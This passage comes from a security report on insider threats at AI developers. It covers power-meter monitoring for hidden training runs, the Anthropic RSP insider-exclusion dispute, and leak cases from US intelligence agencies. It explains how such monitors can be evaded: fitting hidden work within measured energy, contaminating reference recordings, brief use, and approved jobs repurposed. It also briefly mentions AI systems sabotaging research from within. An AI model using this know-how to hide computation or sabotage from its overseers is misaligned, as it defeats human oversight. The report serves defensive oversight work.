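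| Kimpson | Current to the GPU | 1 H200; 23.4 hours | Approved work or not? | Flagged at least 99.9% of undeclared training windows | 0.6% of windows while generating answers; 0.1% while idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues, site meter | Power of the whole site | Simulated data | Is a large training run present? | Detected at least 96% of undisguised runs | 1%, set in advance |

These are good results, but most come from small experiments. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Rahman and Tajdari used servers with up to eight GPUs, and their classifier was over 99 percent accurate on GPU models it had not been trained on. Training spread across several GPUs was easier to recognize than training on one, partly because the GPUs exchange data in a distinctive pattern. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)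 proposes that classifiers could use measurements from network switches as well as AI chips. None of the four studies in the table tested switch traffic by itself.

Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them on a large cluster. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work on one GPU. If 10,000 accelerators each raised alarms at that rate, investigators would receive more than 1,100 an hour. A developer could reduce this number by looking for alarms on many accelerators at once, since a 64-accelerator job should affect all 64, but this would make the system less sensitive to small jobs.

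The monitor can also flag approved work that its reference recordings don't adequately cover. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it. In another check, when the recordings came from a few minutes of a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The reference therefore has to cover every approved activity over several days. This is manageable for an inference service with a few models. For a research cluster, the list of approved activities would change every week, and the study did not test how well the method works with a long list.

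An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from the reference recordings. The monitor responded similarly to training and to ordinary scientific computation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

The site-meter method would help little in the worked example. In its simulations, the target training run accounted for 90 percent of the peak power of the AI work, whereas the insider's 64 accelerators account for well under 1 percent. The method also needs at least two readings a second, while Latif and colleagues recorded power once a minute. Other loads with a regular rhythm, such as large batches of inference, can also trigger a detection. On a research cluster with several approved training runs, detecting one more rhythm would not show that anyone had broken a rule.

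### How much computation a meter can rule out

A determined insider with control over the approved jobs is harder to catch. Kimpson and colleagues studied this worst case for a single accelerator. They wrote the measured energy as

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h is the number of hidden ones, each r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the overhead. The meter measures only E. On an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers and also on their values. The same total energy can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

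Kimpson and colleagues then calculated the most hidden work that a perfectly accurate meter could fail to exclude, even if the inspector had checked the precision of the declared work. This upper limit was 1.16 times everything the accelerator could have computed in the period at the declared precision. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip performs less precise operations faster. The limit combines several worst cases, and no real schedule may reach it. In a test, they fitted hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity within the energy that the declared work could have used.

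The limit falls to 0.34 if the inspector reruns the declared work and knows the chip's operating speed, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the machine's overhead. All these figures assume that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work really ran.

The worst case is less worrying for a developer than for a treaty inspector. An ordinary researcher cannot change how colleagues' jobs run to make room for another job. A senior cluster engineer might be able to, but the developer can lock the chips' operating speed, rerun samples of the approved work and check whether those jobs finished on time. The person who sets a job's expected power should not also configure the job.

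### Copying, approved jobs and brief use

Copying the weights uses almost no computation, so a storage administrator who copies a backup adds little to any machine's power draw, and the residual stays near zero. If the thief runs the copy elsewhere, the developer does not meter the electricity it uses. Since a frontier model fills terabytes, the developer could apply the same accounting to data leaving the site, comparing the volume on each outside connection with a ledger of approved transfers. That would be a separate system with its own errors and administrators.

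Measurement can also miss an approved job that serves an unapproved purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a model produces much the same chip activity when answering questions about sports as when answering questions about cybersecurity. An engineer with permission to run 64 accelerators for an evaluation could use them to plan a fraud, and the power use would match the ledger. Anthropic has a prototype for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights, but that doesn't establish what the outputs were for either. Only a record of the queries, or of the job's code and data, would show the job's purpose.

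Brief use is also hard to detect. Ten minutes on one accelerator adds about 0.13 kWh, while a busy server uses about 192 kWh a day. Five-minute readings should still reveal the job if the ledger lists the server as idle, but when the server is answering customers, normal changes in demand will hide a few extra questions. Reconciliation works best against sustained use of many accelerators, such as fine-tuning a private model or running a large team of AI agents. An insider who wants only a few hours of advice from an unreleased model could avoid notice.

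Requiring measured use to match the ledger has a useful side effect, because an insider who wants a large amount of computing power then needs a ledger entry. To get one, the insider must persuade somebody to approve the job or falsify an approval, and either leaves something for a colleague to question.

### Who owns the meters and the ledger

A reading is independent only if the suspect cannot change it. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that software under the operator's control could forge the GPU's counter readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari agree that their 98.2 percent overall accuracy depends on trustworthy readings. They call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission of the results and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. These safeguards are essential if the suspects run the cluster, but unnecessary if the only suspects are researchers without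 administrator rights.

Accuracy is no guarantee of independence either. Users read the accurate server-level counters on Frontier through the Linux operating system, so an administrator of that system might be able to interfere with the figures. Readings from the management interface pass through the BMC, whose administrators already have considerable power over the server. Each source of readings is therefore useful against some insiders and weak against others:

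| Source of readings | Who usually controls it | Whose unapproved jobs it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| GPU counters | The developer's cluster engineers | Researchers without administrator rights |
| Server power, read through the BMC | Hardware operations staff | Researchers and most cluster engineers |
| Rack power units | The data-center operator | The developer's staff, if they cannot administer the units |
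| Site meter | The data-center operator or electricity supplier | Anyone's, but only very large jobs |
| Separate meters with their own data connection | An internal audit team or outside auditor | Anyone who cannot reach the meters or their records |

The ledger needs the same protection, because a false entry can hide a job just as a false reading can. People who can start jobs should not be able to approve them or edit old entries. Anthropic's planned "eyes on everything" records could supply much of the ledger, but the company would still need physical measurements to find jobs missing from it. It would be sensible for a team outside research to keep the ledger, facilities staff or an auditor to manage the meters, and a third group to compare the two. Both sets of records should go immediately to storage that no system administrator can alter.

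Witnesses also need to be present when the reference recordings for a classifier are made. Kimpson found that if unapproved training is present while the system is learning what is normal, the monitor can later miss such training without raising any alarm on approved work. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be failing to detect unapproved training. Kimpson recommends running known test jobs to see whether the monitor catches them. A developer could run these jobs at random times, without warning the people who operate the cluster, and make them similar enough to approved work to be a real test.

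The people who operate the meters can also become new insiders. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which teams recovered the architectures and weights of neural networks from physical emissions. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could expose information the developer wants to protect, so its operator would need vetting like any other administrator. Reconciliation needs only a reading every few minutes, which should disclose much less. A developer with good server meters and a reliable ledger could reasonably start with these slower readings and add fast probes only where it has to distinguish between kinds of work.

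In a rented cloud, the division of ownership is partly in place. The provider has the electricity readings and the developer has the list of approved jobs, so a dishonest engineer at the developer would have trouble altering both. But the two companies have to share data to compare them. If the provider does the comparison, it learns how the developer uses the machines, the sort of insight into a customer's business that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about. The developer could instead ask for per-server readings and do the comparison itself, but relying on the provider's figures would give it little protection against the provider's own staff. To guard against them, it would need meters in the provider's building that belonged to the developer or an auditor. And if someone at the provider copied the weights and ran them on other machines, those machines would not be in the developer's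 inventory.

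## The view that infrastructure insiders can be left out of scope for now

Separate meters, encrypted memory and servers without administrator logins all cost money, and each leaves somebody the developer still has to trust. A developer can respond by promising to protect its model weights only from outside thieves and most of its staff, while saying openly that it does not yet promise protection from the people with the deepest access. Anthropic did this in May 2025. In November, Habryka's LessWrong post started a dispute about which people the company had left out, and whether they included the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

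### The case for a bounded promise

Almost anyone can try to misuse a public model or break into a developer's network, and the developer knows nothing about most of these people. Far fewer people have deep access to its machines, and their employers can check their backgrounds and supervise their work. Karnofsky argued that a company has its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted, so a commitment to defend against its members adds relatively little security.

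Full protection against infrastructure insiders is expensive because their ordinary work can look like theft. An engineer who repairs a failed training run may have to load, copy and alter the weights. To rule out theft, the developer might need a second engineer to inspect every command, or might have to disconnect its offices and data centers from the internet. Either measure would slow research considerably. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on its new safeguards, that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It already had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related jobs, even without promising to stop its most privileged insiders.

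Karnofsky mainly feared that outsiders, chiefly lone terrorists and small groups, would use the models of 2025 to cause harm. He thought security good enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers would contain that danger. A cloud company's executives might want a rival's weights for commercial reasons, but he did not think this added much to the risk of catastrophe at that level of capability.

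A narrower security commitment is also easier to keep. Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He told Karnofsky that, given the tradeoffs, it was fine to leave out theft by major American competitors as long as the company stated the exclusion clearly.

### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's public commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, set out an AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that cross either of two thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The other is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

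To meet the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. Anthropic excluded state programs aimed specifically at the company. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can develop new kinds of attack that exploit previously unknown software flaws.

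A footnote to the words "internal employees" then divided insiders into two groups:

- *Basic insider risk* comes from an insider without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights." Anthropic promised robust controls against it.
- *Sophisticated insider risk* comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic put this out of scope, along with the risk from insiders whom a state has compromised.

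"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill. A new technician with a standing login to an inference server would be a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department would be a basic one.

The exclusion was much narrower in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect six weeks earlier. In that version, the company promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." An engineer who stole the weights out of greed or resentment, with no government involved, was in scope. Under version 2.2, the same engineer is out of scope if the job includes access to machines that handle the weights. The change altered only one footnote, and Anthropic (2026) calls it "a minor revision" in its public list of policy versions, but it took the people best placed to steal the weights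 out of scope.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, the scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, too few to change the risk significantly. For automated research, it was mainly concerned that AI systems might sabotage its work from within, which generally does not require stealing weights.

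Anthropic still guarded the weights against the insiders it had put out of scope. About a week after the change, it described a system of two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Both measures apply to the employees whom the footnote excludes, so the company was trying to make theft harder for them without promising that it had succeeded.

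### Weak points in the reasons

The small number of possible thieves offers only limited reassurance, because a single thief could sell or publish the weights. Anthropic explains in its safeguards report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its weapons scenarios depend. An insider who would never help a terrorist might still steal the weights for money and have no control over who eventually gets a copy.

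Leaving privileged insiders out also weakens the promise against attackers who remain in scope. Criminal hackers often work through an employee's account, and if that employee can reach the weights, so can the hackers. Critics on LessWrong raised this soon after the change, doubting that a company could be well protected from organized crime without being protected from its own privileged staff. Two-party control partly addresses the problem because someone who hijacks one account still needs another person's approval, but a colleague may well approve a plausible request from a familiar name.

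The critics also thought internal accountability would suffer. Technical employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard doesn't require the company to stop them, an employee who finds an easy way can't say the company has broken its commitment.

Anthropic's reason for leaving these insiders out of scope is weakest for models that can automate AI research. A model that can do a researcher's job would help a competitor or a hostile government speed up its own AI work, which gives either one a motive to recruit an insider. The ASL-3 standard was supposed to suffice until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, so the exclusion would have stayed in force while the weights became much more valuable.

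All of these reasons, like the Security Standard, concern theft and don't address off-books use. The argument that outsiders pose the main danger doesn't apply to off-books use either, since an outsider who has not broken in cannot start an unlogged job on the developer's machines. Anthropic has since taken up this concern, at least by recommending in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the whole industry guard against even the most privileged insiders once AI can automate research.

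### Habryka's charge

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the exclusion did not reach the cloud providers. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.) His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not "insiders," because in the policy that word means people who work at Anthropic.
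3. These companies are not among the ten or so exempt groups either. Their teams would need no state backing and no new kind of attack. If their hacking ability alone qualified them, many more than ten organizations would qualify.
4. Copies of Claude's weights are in the three companies' ordinary data centers, where a team with a senior executive's backing could reach the machines and extract them.
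5. Anthropic is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

The second and third steps depend on how one reads the policy, and the fourth depends on what protects the servers. Habryka had sent Anthropic a rough version of the argument one to two months before he published it. He objected that the company was not doing something it had promised in writing, though he did not consider its choice especially reckless.

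Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude. In a postscript, Habryka added that he suspected Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so less capable attackers could also get in. He offered no evidence beyond reputation and said he was really not confident of this.

### The replies from Anthropic

Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic had made no exceptions for clouds in its ASL-3 protections, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the three providers could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. He also made some comments off the record.

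Clinton's two answers are consistent if a provider can fully meet the ASL-3 standard without being able to stop its own most privileged people. But a reader of the public reply could easily conclude that the weights were safe from the providers, while the later answer means only that Anthropic had not promised this.

Karnofsky also replied that the May update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He counted anyone with authorized access as an insider, whoever employed them, and cited a CISA page on insider threats that seemed to support him. He considered this a natural category because people with authorized access are hard to stop for much the same reasons wherever they work. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

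Habryka thought this reading led to absurd results, because Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing technology companies, ask them not to use the weights, and still claim to be following its policy. He had discussed the question with between 5 and 15 people and reported that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's definition natural. He had also asked Claude and Gemini, and both agreed with him. These informal inquiries are evidence of how outsiders understand the policy, not of what its drafters meant. Another commenter searched RAND's report on securing weights for the word "insider." One passage gave company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are other kinds, but almost all the other passages mentioned only employees.

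The text supports Habryka on this point. The footnote is attached to "internal employees," and Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. A separate clause covers partners and requires the company to document how its models meet the standard in someone else's environment. Security specialists often count contractors and partners as insiders, but a company that uses "insider" that way in a public promise needs to say so, and the policy's glossary has no entry for the word.

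### From access to machines to authorized access to weights

The meaning of "access" also changed during the exchange. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to model weights. Habryka answered that this was beside the point, because hardly anyone at a cloud provider would be authorized to read Claude's weights, but many people could reach the machines, and theft does not require authorization. He noted that the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights.

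Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently. On his reading the exclusion covers fewer people, so Anthropic has promised more:

| Who is excluded | Cloud technician who can reach the servers but may not read the weights | Cloud executive who orders a theft | Anthropic engineer who runs the servers but may not read the weights |
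|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the machines (Habryka's reading) | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the machines | Out of scope | Out of scope if the executive has such access | Out of scope |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | In scope | In scope unless authorized | In scope |

Habryka concluded that his accusation now held even on Karnofsky's terms, because data-center managers and most executives at the providers would be in scope. Karnofsky did not accept all of Habryka's inferences, but he agreed that the promise covers partners' employees with physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic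 had vetted its partners' controls.

Habryka had inferred that Anthropic would not object if a provider's chief executive downloaded Claude's weights and studied them. Karnofsky corrected him, saying that a theft by someone out of scope would still be a security incident.

By this stage they largely agreed that a technician at a cloud provider was in scope, but disagreed about whether that technician could steal the weights, which neither had tested. The closest the thread came to technical evidence was when another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro controls to counter Habryka's reading of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper.

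### Thousands of people, or fewer than a hundred

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would qualify as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's first definition. He and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no total, but said that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition.

Both figures could be right, because Habryka's larger one covers people who can reach the machines physically or over a network, while Karnofsky was counting people authorized to access the weights. Habryka did not explain how he reached his figure, and Anthropic has not published one. Later in the thread, Habryka suggested that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, then added that it might be only tens, because he didn't know whom the providers had authorized.

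The difference matters a great deal if everyone counted could steal the weights. Suppose, as in Nevo's illustration, that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them and decides independently. The chance of at least one theft is then about 5 to 10 percent with 50 to 100 people, and about 86 to 95 percent with 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky would object that most of the larger group could not get the weights out, and if he is right, the second calculation greatly exaggerates the danger. But Anthropic's published reason for the exclusion depends on few people being able to steal the weights, so the company needs to know how many could, even if it keeps the number private.

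The number of excluded people at Anthropic itself is also uncertain, because the policy does not define what counts as a system that processes model weights. The group may be small if only the servers that load the weights count, but it could include a large share of the technical staff if the research tools that send work to those servers count as well.

Habryka's other numbers are personal guesses, not based on data about the companies. They include his odds that a provider has a capable espionage team and would risk using it, and his 75 percent confidence that a neutral judge would prefer his reading of "insider," which he offered to bet on. Karnofsky did not put numbers on his doubts.

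### Words, facts and acceptable risk

Much of the dispute was about wording, which Anthropic could have settled with a paragraph. Habryka would have preferred an explicit exception for major cloud providers, but would also have accepted a different word from "insider" or at least a definition of it. A few examples would help more than an abstract definition. The company could say whether the standard covers a cloud technician, a cloud executive, a contractor who repairs servers, and one of its own cluster engineers. Publishing these answers would not help a thief. Anthropic already had a process for resolving unintentional ambiguity in the policy. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide what it meant, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next update.

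The disagreement over whether a provider's staff could extract the weights is factual, so a better definition wouldn't resolve it. Anthropic says partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, approval of access, code review by more than one person, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. Those controls are a reasonable defense against an employee acting alone. The company does not say whether they would stop someone with physical access to a running server, or an executive who can overrule the staff operating the controls. The physical attacks it describes involve offices, devices and employees, but not the racks where the models run.

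Clinton had a fair reason not to discuss particular partners, because the details could help an attacker and may be confidential. An independent reviewer could examine them privately and publish only the conclusions. For each provider, the reviewer would need to establish how many people can reach a server that runs Claude, whether any of them can read the server's memory, and who can alter the access logs. The reviewer should also ask whether a test team with physical access has tried to extract the weights. Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models meet the standard in partners' environments, so much of this material should already exist.

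Disclosure is less useful for settling how much risk is acceptable. Habryka and Karnofsky both thought a developer could reasonably decline to defend against its largest cloud providers in 2025, but they differed over how likely a theft by one of those providers was and how much harm would follow. Someone who worries mainly about amateur terrorists will accept leaving infrastructure insiders out of scope for longer than someone who worries about rival companies racing to build more powerful AI, or about an insider secretly using a model to take control of the company.

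Anthropic could still make its judgment easier to assess by publishing a rough count of the people it excludes and an estimate of how much money and research time covering them would take. It could also name in advance the capability at which the exclusion ends. In version 2.2 the company said only that it would keep improving its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels, which gave employees and outsiders no date or test for when the exclusion would end.

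## Whether privileged administrators abuse their access: evidence from intelligence leaks

The case for leaving privileged insiders out of scope depends on the assumption that an employer can choose and supervise a small group well enough to make theft unlikely. American intelligence agencies make the same assumption about the people who run their computers, and they probably do more than AI companies to justify it. They investigate applicants' backgrounds and give some of them polygraph tests, and a leaker can go to prison for decades.

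Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency (NSA), Joshua Schulte at the CIA and Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard all had technical jobs on classified systems and leaked material from them between 2012 and 2023. Official investigators with access to internal records wrote up all three cases, so the public knows far more about them than about most insider thefts at companies.

### Edward Snowden at the NSA

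In March 2012 Snowden moved to an NSA site in Hawaii as a systems administrator for the contractor Dell. According to the House Intelligence Committee's partly redacted *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), his duties included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. The NSA allowed administrators to use programs that download files in bulk, so he had the means to collect documents and an innocent reason to do so.

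Snowden began mass downloads on July 12, 2012, and by the committee's count removed more than 1.5 million documents. The volume of traffic set off no alarm because moving data was his job. A fellow administrator noticed that his personal network drive was much fuller than most people's and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. He also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' drives, and several co-workers gave him their login credentials when he asked.

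In March 2013 he took a new job as an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. It let him read more documents but gave him no reason to visit his old office, about 20 minutes' drive away. He returned there after hours to take documents out. Evidently he could still enter and use the office after leaving the job that required it.

The committee said the NSA could have detected misuse of the bulk-download programs, disabled removable storage on the workstations of people who didn't need it, and required two people for every transfer to a removable device. The committee called these changes relatively simple and concluded that they would have greatly reduced the number of files he took, or stopped him altogether.

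Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 while on leave. Booz Allen started looking for him when he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA on June 5, nearly 11 months after the mass downloads began and the same day *The Guardian* published the first story based on his documents.

The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and his supporters reject the committee's conclusions, including the suggestion that petty disputes at work motivated him more than conscience. The committee's staff did not interview him and had only second-hand accounts of what his co-workers had said. The dispute matters less here because the committee's dates and account of the downloads came largely from NSA records and don't depend on his motives.

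### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers. For a time he was also an administrator of the system where he and his colleagues developed their hacking tools. After a dispute with another developer, the CIA transferred him to a different branch in March 2016. He then used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project that the transfer had taken him off, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

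The CIA noticed this abuse within weeks. Managers warned Schulte and ordered that administrator privileges be moved from the developers to another division. But before losing his privileges, Schulte had opened an administrator session on one server, and nobody closed it. On April 20 he used that session to regain access, copied the center's development archives from the backups, and deleted hundreds of log files.

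Administrators changed passwords four days before the theft but did not revoke Schulte's access to the server that hosted the virtual machines, according to testimony in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020). Of these cases, this one most closely matches the dependence argument, because the CIA tightened control of an application its developers used but left Schulte with control of the layer beneath it.

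The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) also found that users shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and the network lacked user activity monitoring and thorough server logs. Even so, the network had passed the agency's certification and met every requirement then in force. The CIA monitored its main office network much more closely than systems like this one, which individual units ran themselves, and its regular security reviews of privileged staff also concentrated on the main network. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its security team watched the corporate network while researchers ran their own cluster.

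The CIA learned of the theft on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing the material under the name Vault 7. Schulte had copied it ten and a half months earlier. Investigators could still only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Their report became public after prosecutors used a redacted excerpt as evidence in court and Sen. Ron Wyden's office announced in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that the senator had obtained it.

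### Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

Teixeira was a technician with an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. His main duty was to maintain and repair other people's classified workstations, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He used a secure workstation to run hundreds of searches unrelated to that work, and from about January 2022 he shared the results on Discord, a chat platform.

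Jack Teixeira needed an account on a top-secret network to maintain it, and the account also let him read the intelligence stored there. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) points out that technicians need access to a system but not to its content. Some members of his unit had assumed that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found. The Inspector General considered it improper that the unit encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered.

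At night, when no intelligence mission was under way, the three crew members on duty were the only people in the secure building. Their main job was to watch the ventilation system and answer the phones. Each could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed.

Colleagues saw him reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and taking notes on it in September. In October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to draw on secrets he had no need to know. His superiors told him to stop, but a colleague saw him reading intelligence again in January 2023. People in his unit therefore knew of up to four incidents before his arrest.

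Three people in his chain of supervision knew they had to report such incidents to security officials and intentionally did not report them in full. Some members of the unit feared the officials might "overreact." When the squadron finally contacted the officials, it gave them a much milder account and withheld the written records. The Inspector General concluded that a proper report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months.

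The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, 2023, about 15 months after he began sharing the material. He had shared it with a small group, but it later spread much more widely, Good Morning America reported. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 members, removed the wing's commander and reassigned the intelligence group's mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

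More logging, especially of printing, would have helped the unit somewhat. But people had already seen the warning signs and reported them to supervisors who preferred to deal with the matter quietly. An AI developer that sends alerts about a cluster engineer only to that engineer's manager runs the same risk.

### Chelsea Manning, an analyst

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq whose job was to read classified reports. She did not have administrator privileges. In early 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. Someone she had confided in online reported her to the authorities, who arrested her that May.

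A very large leak therefore doesn't require control of the infrastructure. Snowden and Teixeira didn't need it for much of what they did either, since they often read or downloaded documents as an analyst might. Manning's counterpart at an AI developer is a researcher who has permission to load the weights. Application-level controls such as download limits, approvals and query logs can restrain that researcher considerably, but they could do little to restrain someone in the position of Schulte, who controlled the server itself and deleted its logs.

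| Person | What the job allowed | Control that was missing or unenforced | Time until discovery | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, contract systems administrator, later analyst | Moving files in bulk between NSA servers | Two people for transfers to removable storage; limits on removable storage | Nearly 11 months | He disappeared, and newspapers published | Criminal charges; in Russia since June 2013 and still there when the House committee reported in 2016 |
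| Schulte, developer and temporary administrator | Running a development server and its programs | Complete removal of old privileges; monitoring of users | 10½ months | WikiLeaks published | 40 years in prison, partly for unrelated crimes |
| Teixeira, technician | Maintaining classified workstations and networks | Separation of maintenance from content; reporting of incidents | About 15 months | Documents spread online | 15 years in prison |
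| Manning, intelligence analyst | Reading classified reports | Limits on bulk copying and removable storage | About four months | An online acquaintance reported her | 35-year sentence, which President Obama shortened; released in 2017 |

### What the NSA changed

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA drew up 40 security measures called Secure the Net. In August 2013, its director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work. The agency also planned to require two people for sensitive tasks. Congress reinforced this by directing it to apply a two-person rule to Tier 3 administrators and some Tier 2 administrators.

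According to the House Intelligence Committee, many of the measures, including some fairly simple ones, were still unfinished in July 2014, more than a year after the first disclosures. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures.

The Department of Defense Inspector General then checked seven of the measures that dealt with privileged access. The audit, finished in August 2016, gives the best public evidence on whether the reforms worked:

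| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Create graded levels of administrator access | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
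| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

The two-person rule that the auditors tested governed entry to rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors saw unlocked server racks inside those rooms. The same problem could arise in an AI data center if two people enter together but then work on open racks in different aisles, where neither is watching the other.

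A two-person rule for commands and data transfers would have affected Snowden more directly than one for physical entry, but such a rule works only if the second person is willing to refuse. Snowden's co-workers gave him their credentials, and some of them would probably have approved his transfers too, unless the rule required them to look at what he was moving.

The audit does not support the claim that the NSA achieved its 90 percent cut. The agency did not know how many privileged users it had when the leaks began, and it later lost the hand-kept spreadsheet behind its first estimate. It withdrew privileges from some people and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted before the leaks. The NSA made everyone in that group reapply, and the group also grew over the following year.

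Other accounts are more favorable to the NSA. Forensic Legibility's *Classified System Access Authority Failure Through Role-Exceeding Privilege Allocation at NSA*, an anonymous web page, presents the 90 percent reduction as accomplished. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the audit, says that the NSA culled its system administrators. The NSA may have done so, since system administrators are only some of the people with privileged access and the public version of the audit redacts most of the numbers. But if so, the NSA could not give the auditors figures to prove it, though they asked repeatedly.

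The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. In some cases, NSA officials wrote the internal report on a measure only after declaring the measure complete. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently after the leak, that it now had several layers of defense, and that it had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors agreed that no agency could eliminate the risk of insiders, but they did not change their findings. In July 2018, five years after Snowden's disclosures, the security company Sophos reported that a further audit had found the two-person controls still not properly implemented in data centers and equipment rooms.

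Agencies were also slow to learn from each other's breaches. Schulte copied the CIA's archives almost three years after Snowden's leaks became public. The CIA's task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in government. Teixeira's disclosures began almost six years after Schulte's theft. As a technician, he could still read top-secret intelligence because he maintained the computers that displayed it.

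The NSA's experience is a poor test of whether two-person rules and smaller teams work, because the agency never fully applied them. It is better evidence of how organizations implement such controls. The NSA had a large budget, a recent disaster and pressure from Congress, but it still took years to put basic controls on its administrators, and in the meantime it reported more progress than auditors could find. When an AI developer announces that it has introduced such controls, someone who can inspect the machines in person therefore needs to check the claim.

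### How likely is an administrator to act?

The agencies learned the extent of all three leaks because the material became public. A foreign government that buys secrets from an insider has reason to keep quiet about it. The CIA's task force acknowledged that if Schulte had stolen the files for a hostile state and nobody had published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss." It thought the same was true of the vast majority of the data on systems of that kind. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they overrepresent insiders who wanted the material made public.

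Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took classified material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016, which suggests that extensive theft can stay hidden for years. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of digital data, but prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it to anyone.

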